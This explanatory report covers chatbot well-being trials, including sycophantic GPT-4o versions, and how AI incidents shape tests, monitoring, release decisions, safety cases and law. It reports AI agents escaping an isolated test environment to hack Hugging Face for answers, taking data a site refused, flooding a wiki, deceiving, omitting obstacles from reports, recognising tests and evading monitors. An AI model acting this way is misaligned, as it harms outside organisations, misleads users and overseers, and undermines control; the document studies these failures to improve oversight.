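Researchers can go beyond users' reactions by randomly assigning people to different chatbots and comparing their lives weeks later. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of this kind, run by MIT and OpenAI with 981 people. Participants used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. The researchers also varied whether participants discussed personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness,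 contact with other people and unhealthy use of the chatbot.

The revised paper reports no significant effects from these assignments. Participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they chose how long to spend, so the random assignment cannot explain why. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial also could not show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked to a companion chatbot for 21 days while a comparison group played word games. The researchers found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Low participation is unlikely to explain this, because both groups kept to their daily task on more than six days a week. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks, but the difference had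 disappeared by the end of the study.

A trial by the UK's AI Security Institute shows that even a short conversation with an AI can affect what people do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks after the conversation, and the figure was 60% for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations.

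The advice did not produce a lasting improvement in well-being. Sharma and colleagues report that another randomised trial, led by Hannah Rose Kirk, also found no clear long-term benefit from repeated conversations with AI.

The 75% figure is self-reported, and some people may have planned to do the same thing anyway. People also do not follow advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants were less likely to adopt an AI system's moral advice when it gave poor reasons. This tendency offers some protection against obviously bad advice, but less against a false claim supported by a persuasive argument.

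*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a randomised trial of an AI programme to support students' well-being at several institutions. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster among students who used the programme. Their resilience also rose, while the control group's stayed about the same. The emotional benefits were mainly increases in positive feelings such as calm, rather than reductions in depression or anxiety. The programme was built for this purpose, so a general chatbot may not have the same effects.

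### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Unlike the trials described so far, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the behaviour that went wrong in the GPT-4o update. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to agree with users and support their views, another to stay neutral, and a third to challenge users. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of these versions or to a group without AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks.

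People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood after their conversations than those who used the neutral one. But they reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. The effect size, which is the difference divided by the typical spread between people, was 0.20. This means a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

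The sycophantic version also narrowed the gap between people's willingness to ask the AI for advice and their willingness to ask friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. It did not reduce the time they spent with others, and the three versions did not differ in their effect on general emotional well-being. A developer who measured only loneliness or mood would have concluded that sycophancy was harmless.

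These effects are small. The evidence for the fall in social satisfaction is also weaker than a single significant result suggests, because the researchers had classed that measure as exploratory. They chose topics on which agreement could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effects might be smaller in everyday use. About 16% of people with a chatbot did not complete all the sessions. Three weeks is too short to show whether the effects would grow, level off or disappear.

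The researchers argue that even a small effect matters when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. This is reasonable if the effect lasts and applies to ordinary products, which this trial alone can't establish. Unlike the surveys, though, the trial assigned participants at random, which makes it much less likely that the groups differed from the start.

In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with a third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A company that released the most popular version would therefore release the sycophantic one, which left people less satisfied with their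 social lives.

### What users can report and what they cannot see

Users are good judges of properties they experience directly. They can tell a developer that a chatbot is rude, refuses harmless requests or keeps offering help they don't want. They can also report failures with a visible result, such as lost data or a promised document that never arrives. Complaints and drops in users' mood can reveal such problems even when no one thought to test for them.

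People can report their own loneliness, lost sleep or difficulty cutting down on chatbot use, so surveys measure some signs of dependence fairly directly. But people cannot reliably tell whether the chatbot caused these problems, because they do not know how they would have felt without it. Establishing the cause requires a comparison group.

Users find accuracy harder to judge, especially on subjects where they need advice, as the medical trial by Bean and colleagues showed. They notice some sycophancy, as many did with the GPT-4o update, but they are less likely to object when a chatbot quietly agrees with something they already believe.

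Users may also not want to report a failure that harms someone else. A person who gets help with a scam or a weapon got what they asked for and may well give the reply a thumbs up. The victim never sees the conversation, so they can't rate it. Developers therefore have to measure resistance to misuse with tests and audits that do not depend on user satisfaction.

A user also cannot see how often a failure occurs. If a rare failure became twice as common, most users would never encounter it, either before or after the change. Only someone who samples many users' conversations could detect the increase.

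## How incidents and monitoring results change tests and release decisions

An incident can reveal a failure that a developer's tests and monitoring missed. In 2026, this happened repeatedly when AI agents did things that people had not authorised. After these incidents, OpenAI wrote new tests for unauthorised actions and changed how it trains its models. In September, it also held back a new model that did badly at keeping to authorised actions.

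### From an incident to a test

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking skill, OpenAI agents left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. They were looking for answers to the test, ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that ran with fewer safeguards than a released product. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appeared to be linked to such tests.

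OpenAI's investigation identified conditions that made the failure more likely. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among these 198. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but some carried on because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. A test made only of solvable tasks would probably have missed this behaviour, since it appeared mainly when agents worked for a long time on problems they could not solve as intended.

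OpenAI then built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, which suggests that the released product would be much less likely to fail in this way. But OpenAI gives no absolute rates, and a fall from 50% to 0.5%, for example, would still leave many failures among millions of tasks.

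OpenAI also changed what its graders reward. In one incident, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had rejected its request. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the automated grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the behaviour. A grader that scores only the answer can reward an agent for breaking the rules, which makes rule-breaking more likely after further training. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that also assess how the agent did the task and reward it for stopping when the task is impossible.

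OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is weak evidence that the monitor would catch future incidents, because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the Hugging Face incident. A better test came on September 20, when an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot although it was supposed to be offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours.

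The monitor had detected the problem quickly, but the response was too slow. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes rules under which staff should pause an activity after a serious alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has also built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control speeds up only the last step, because someone or something still has to give the order.

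### Tests that rank two models in opposite orders

The forbidden-target test in GPT-6 Astra's system card closely resembles the July incident. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol but did worse in AISI's simulated hacking exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports the AISI results.

| Share of runs in which the model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
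|---|---|---|
| Attacked the forbidden target (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completed an unauthorised attack on a simulated software supplier (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

One possible explanation is that OpenAI's training reduced the behaviour seen in July without making the model respect limits in general. Another is that AISI counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. Astra is better at hacking, so it might complete more attacks even if both models attempted the same number. Counting attempts separately would help distinguish these explanations. AISI also ran the exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it cautions that Astra may have suspected it was in a simulation.

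A developer that tests mainly for its last incident could easily overestimate its progress. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI trained this version of Astra to attack only targets that a researcher has authorised, and that its launch safety test again draws on the July incident. Such a test is worth having, but OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble that one.

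Outside evaluators may think of failures that the developer has not considered. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI announced in November with four such evaluators. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The evaluators' work will be more useful if they can publish findings that are unwelcome to OpenAI.

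### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September because of the model's results in internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes continued without asking for permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

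The model had improved in another respect, as it was less likely to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it difficult to make an agent persistent while keeping it within its limits. As the July incident shows, the persistence that makes an agent useful after an ordinary failure can also lead it to look for a way around a restriction. A developer therefore needs to measure both persistence and adherence to limits on the same version of a model, since training that improves one may worsen the other.

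Test results clearly changed a release decision here, but it is less clear how much the July incident contributed. OpenAI says it has strengthened its alignment requirements since then, so a model with the same scores might have passed in June. But the company also found that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor, which could have stopped the release under the old requirements too. The press accounts give no failure rates, and OpenAI has published no number for the "bar". The agent that reached the chatbot on September 20 was a different model.

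Customers never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can check whether it would have behaved as badly with them as it did in the tests. This is a general problem with using release decisions to judge tests, because developers are least likely to collect data from public use on the models that do worst. A developer can partly make up for the missing data by monitoring a small internal trial, if the safeguards are strong enough to make one acceptable.

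On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Its system card reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, but the new model more often left out known obstacles when reporting its work and showed more signs of recognising tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. That may be right, but recognising a test can make a model behave either better or worse, so greater awareness doesn't establish that the scores are too favourable. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra also doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on the version it had rejected.

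OpenAI has also changed its procedures. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it commits to training its most advanced models without live internet access and to requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the training environment. These measures reduce the harm an agent can do during training, but customers will give released agents internet access, so the agents' own behaviour still matters.

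### What incidents can and cannot establish

One incident can prove that a failure is possible, and a good investigation can identify the conditions that led to it and the harm it did. But estimating how often the failure happens also requires knowing how many times the agents were used and how thoroughly anyone looked for failures.

Public counts of OpenAI's incidents illustrate the problem. Forlini found 19 on the company's disclosure page in mid-October. A month later, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents but told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that the larger number does not mean 80 successful attacks and that no court has tested the allegations. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (NPR, 2026) quotes a statement to NPR in which OpenAI objected that the suit singles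 it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

Even if 80 is correct, it is a count rather than a rate. Eighty incidents in 100,000 agent runs would be 80 per 100,000, while 80 in 10 million would be 0.8 per 100,000. The count also depends on what the developer treats as one incident. In September, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible and now calls the whole episode the "wiki incident". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it considered it similar to cases it had already made public.

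The count of incidents also rises when a developer searches more thoroughly. Most of the 19 incidents took place in May or June, but OpenAI did not find or disclose them until months later, so the public record at the end of June showed very little wrong with its agents. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company was spending $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of data and had notified more than 100 organisations. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so it may find more incidents even if its agents are behaving better.

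For the same reason, incident counts cannot be used to rank companies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed cases of agents acting without authorisation, sometimes months afterwards. A company with few reported incidents may have safer agents or fewer agents, or it may have searched less thoroughly. Ranking companies by their disclosures would also penalise those that searched hardest and published most.

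Databases compiled from news reports are also limited by what journalists cover. The OECD, for example, runs an AI incident monitor that classifies news articles. One entry, *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), concerns a company's warning about future models. The monitor labels it a "hazard" because no harm had occurred, but someone who counted all entries would include it alongside real attacks. Such databases are good sources of test ideas, but to estimate a rate, a developer has to sample its own traffic, or an evaluator has to count failures in a known number of runs, as AISI did.

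### Safety cases

A developer can bring tests, monitoring and incidents together in a safety case, as companies with driverless cars must do in California. A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them as one way for AI developers to explain why they consider a system safe enough.

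The forecast for emotional reliance from OpenAI's replay of past conversations can serve as a small example. The limit of 20 is invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 20 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies in ordinary use foster emotional reliance |
| Evidence | The replay produced a forecast of 10.6 per 100,000 |
| Argument | The old conversations resemble future ones, the replay behaves like the real product, and the grader recognises the failure |

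The forecast of 10.6 is below the limit of 20, which supports the claim, but the margin is small. The real rate would exceed the limit if the forecast were too low by a factor of 1.9. OpenAI's median error was a factor of 1.5, which would put the real rate at 15.9, still within the limit. But five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low by more than a factor of two. If the developer had known that errors this large were so common, it could have required a forecast of at most half the limit, and the forecast of 10.6 would have narrowly failed.

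After release, the graders flagged 32.1 replies per 100,000. If this rate comes from all of the roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations in the study, it represents about 225 flagged replies, with a 95% range of about 28 to 36 per 100,000. Random variation therefore can't explain why the rate is above 20, but grading errors could. The true rate would be below 20 if more than 38% of the flags were false and the graders had missed no failures.

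The developer should therefore have people read the flagged replies, which would take a small team a few days, and a sample of the replies that the grader passed. If most of the flags are correct, the observations refute the claim, and the developer should withdraw it. The developer should then find out which part of the argument was wrong, for instance by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations.

What to do about the model is a separate decision. A rate of 32 per 100,000 might justify new instructions or further training, while a much higher rate could justify restoring the previous version. It's best to decide before release which rates will trigger each response, for example a review above 20 and a return to the previous version above 100. Otherwise, a company with a popular new product will be tempted to conclude that the limit was too strict.

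The failures should also change the next safety case. The developer can add the flagged conversations to its test set and, because the forecast missed by this much, require a wider margin for the next one.

A claim that a model stays within its authorised scope needs different evidence because one failure could do serious damage. Before July, OpenAI relied heavily on the isolation of its test environment and did not run its reasoning monitors on the evaluations involved. The incident showed that isolation was not enough. A stronger case would argue that the model rarely tries to escape, that the environment stops most attempts, and that monitors and staff stop the rest in time. Each part needs its own test. The developer can't simply multiply the three failure rates, because a model skilled enough to escape may also be better at evading the monitor.

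OpenAI has only begun to use safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it is doubtful that AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. In November, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases. A full case for a released model would have to include claims that data from real use could refute.

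### What the law requires

Three sets of rules are especially relevant to the largest AI developers. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and further duties if their models pose systemic risk. Providers can follow the Act's voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance. California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act are binding state laws.

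| Rules | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | General monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | No |
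| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | No |

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report on each new model when they release it. They send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company commits under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models.

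The incident duties cover severe events, so they would miss most of the failures in this field. SB 53, for instance, treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It separately covers models that deceive their developers to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of OpenAI's 80 alleged incidents may fall outside both categories, and a chatbot that gradually makes thousands of people more dependent probably would too. California's lawsuit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to IBTimes UK.

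Internal models can also cause incidents, as when agents that were not part of a public product attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly covers released models, but it extends to some internal uses in which a model might evade oversight. In September, OpenAI introduced its own rules for disclosing misalignment because the industry had no common standard. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that the company may now disclose an incident before it has fixed the cause.

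None of the three sets of rules explicitly requires a developer to publish a forecast from its tests and compare it with the rate in use. The EU code comes closest. Under the code, evaluations should be a suitable guide to a model's behaviour outside the test, and developers should use monitoring after release to reconsider their risk assessments. A developer that follows the code may well make such comparisons internally, but it could probably comply without publishing both numbers. The code also concerns systemic risks, not everyday failures such as flattery.

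### Whether to publish forecasts before release

A law or voluntary standard could require developers to publish their forecasts before releasing a model. The main argument is that nobody could then change a forecast after seeing the result. In OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4, for example, the apparent advantage of its method varied considerably as the researchers revised their forecasts and corrected errors. OpenAI disclosed those changes, but another company might not.

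Published forecasts would also create a track record. After ten releases, outsiders could calculate how often a company's forecasts were too low by a factor of two and use that to judge the margin in its next safety case. Regulators could see which model needed attention without first agreeing on a single acceptable rate for every product. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, has argued more broadly that people outside the companies must be able to examine the evidence behind decisions about AI development, according to The Indian Express.

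Developers have reason to resist publishing forecasts, because one that proves too low could become evidence in a lawsuit, particularly now that California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. They might protect themselves by publishing forecasts so high that no result could exceed them. A scoring rule that penalises overestimates as well as underestimates would discourage this, though it would not remove the legal risk. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Lawmakers could protect honest forecasts of other failures in a similar way.

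Forecasts could also help attackers by showing which kind of dangerous request a model is most likely to answer. This risk is serious for weapons and hacking but small for emotional reliance or invented facts. For the more dangerous subjects, a developer could give its forecasts to a regulator or an outside evaluator and publish a less detailed summary.

Another objection is that the figures would mislead people who compared companies. A developer with a strict grader would forecast more failures than one with a lenient grader, even if their models behaved identically. Comparing each company's forecasts only with its own results would be safer at first. Even then, a company could make a forecast come true by changing the grader after release, so the forecast should identify the exact version of the grader, and an outsider should keep a copy.

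Forecasts are hard to time because a developer that sees a bad one ought to change the model, and the forecast then no longer applies. Requiring a new forecast for every late change could delay useful fixes, including safety fixes. One solution is to give the final forecast to an outside evaluator on the day of release and publish it a few months later with the observed rate. The public would have to wait, but the developer could not revise the forecast in the meantime.

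OpenAI already publishes some forecasts from replayed conversations, so at least one large company can do it. Smaller developers may have too little traffic to forecast rare failures, and developers of open-weight models cannot observe most of their models' use. A requirement to publish such forecasts could reasonably begin with widely used chatbots and failures common enough to measure.
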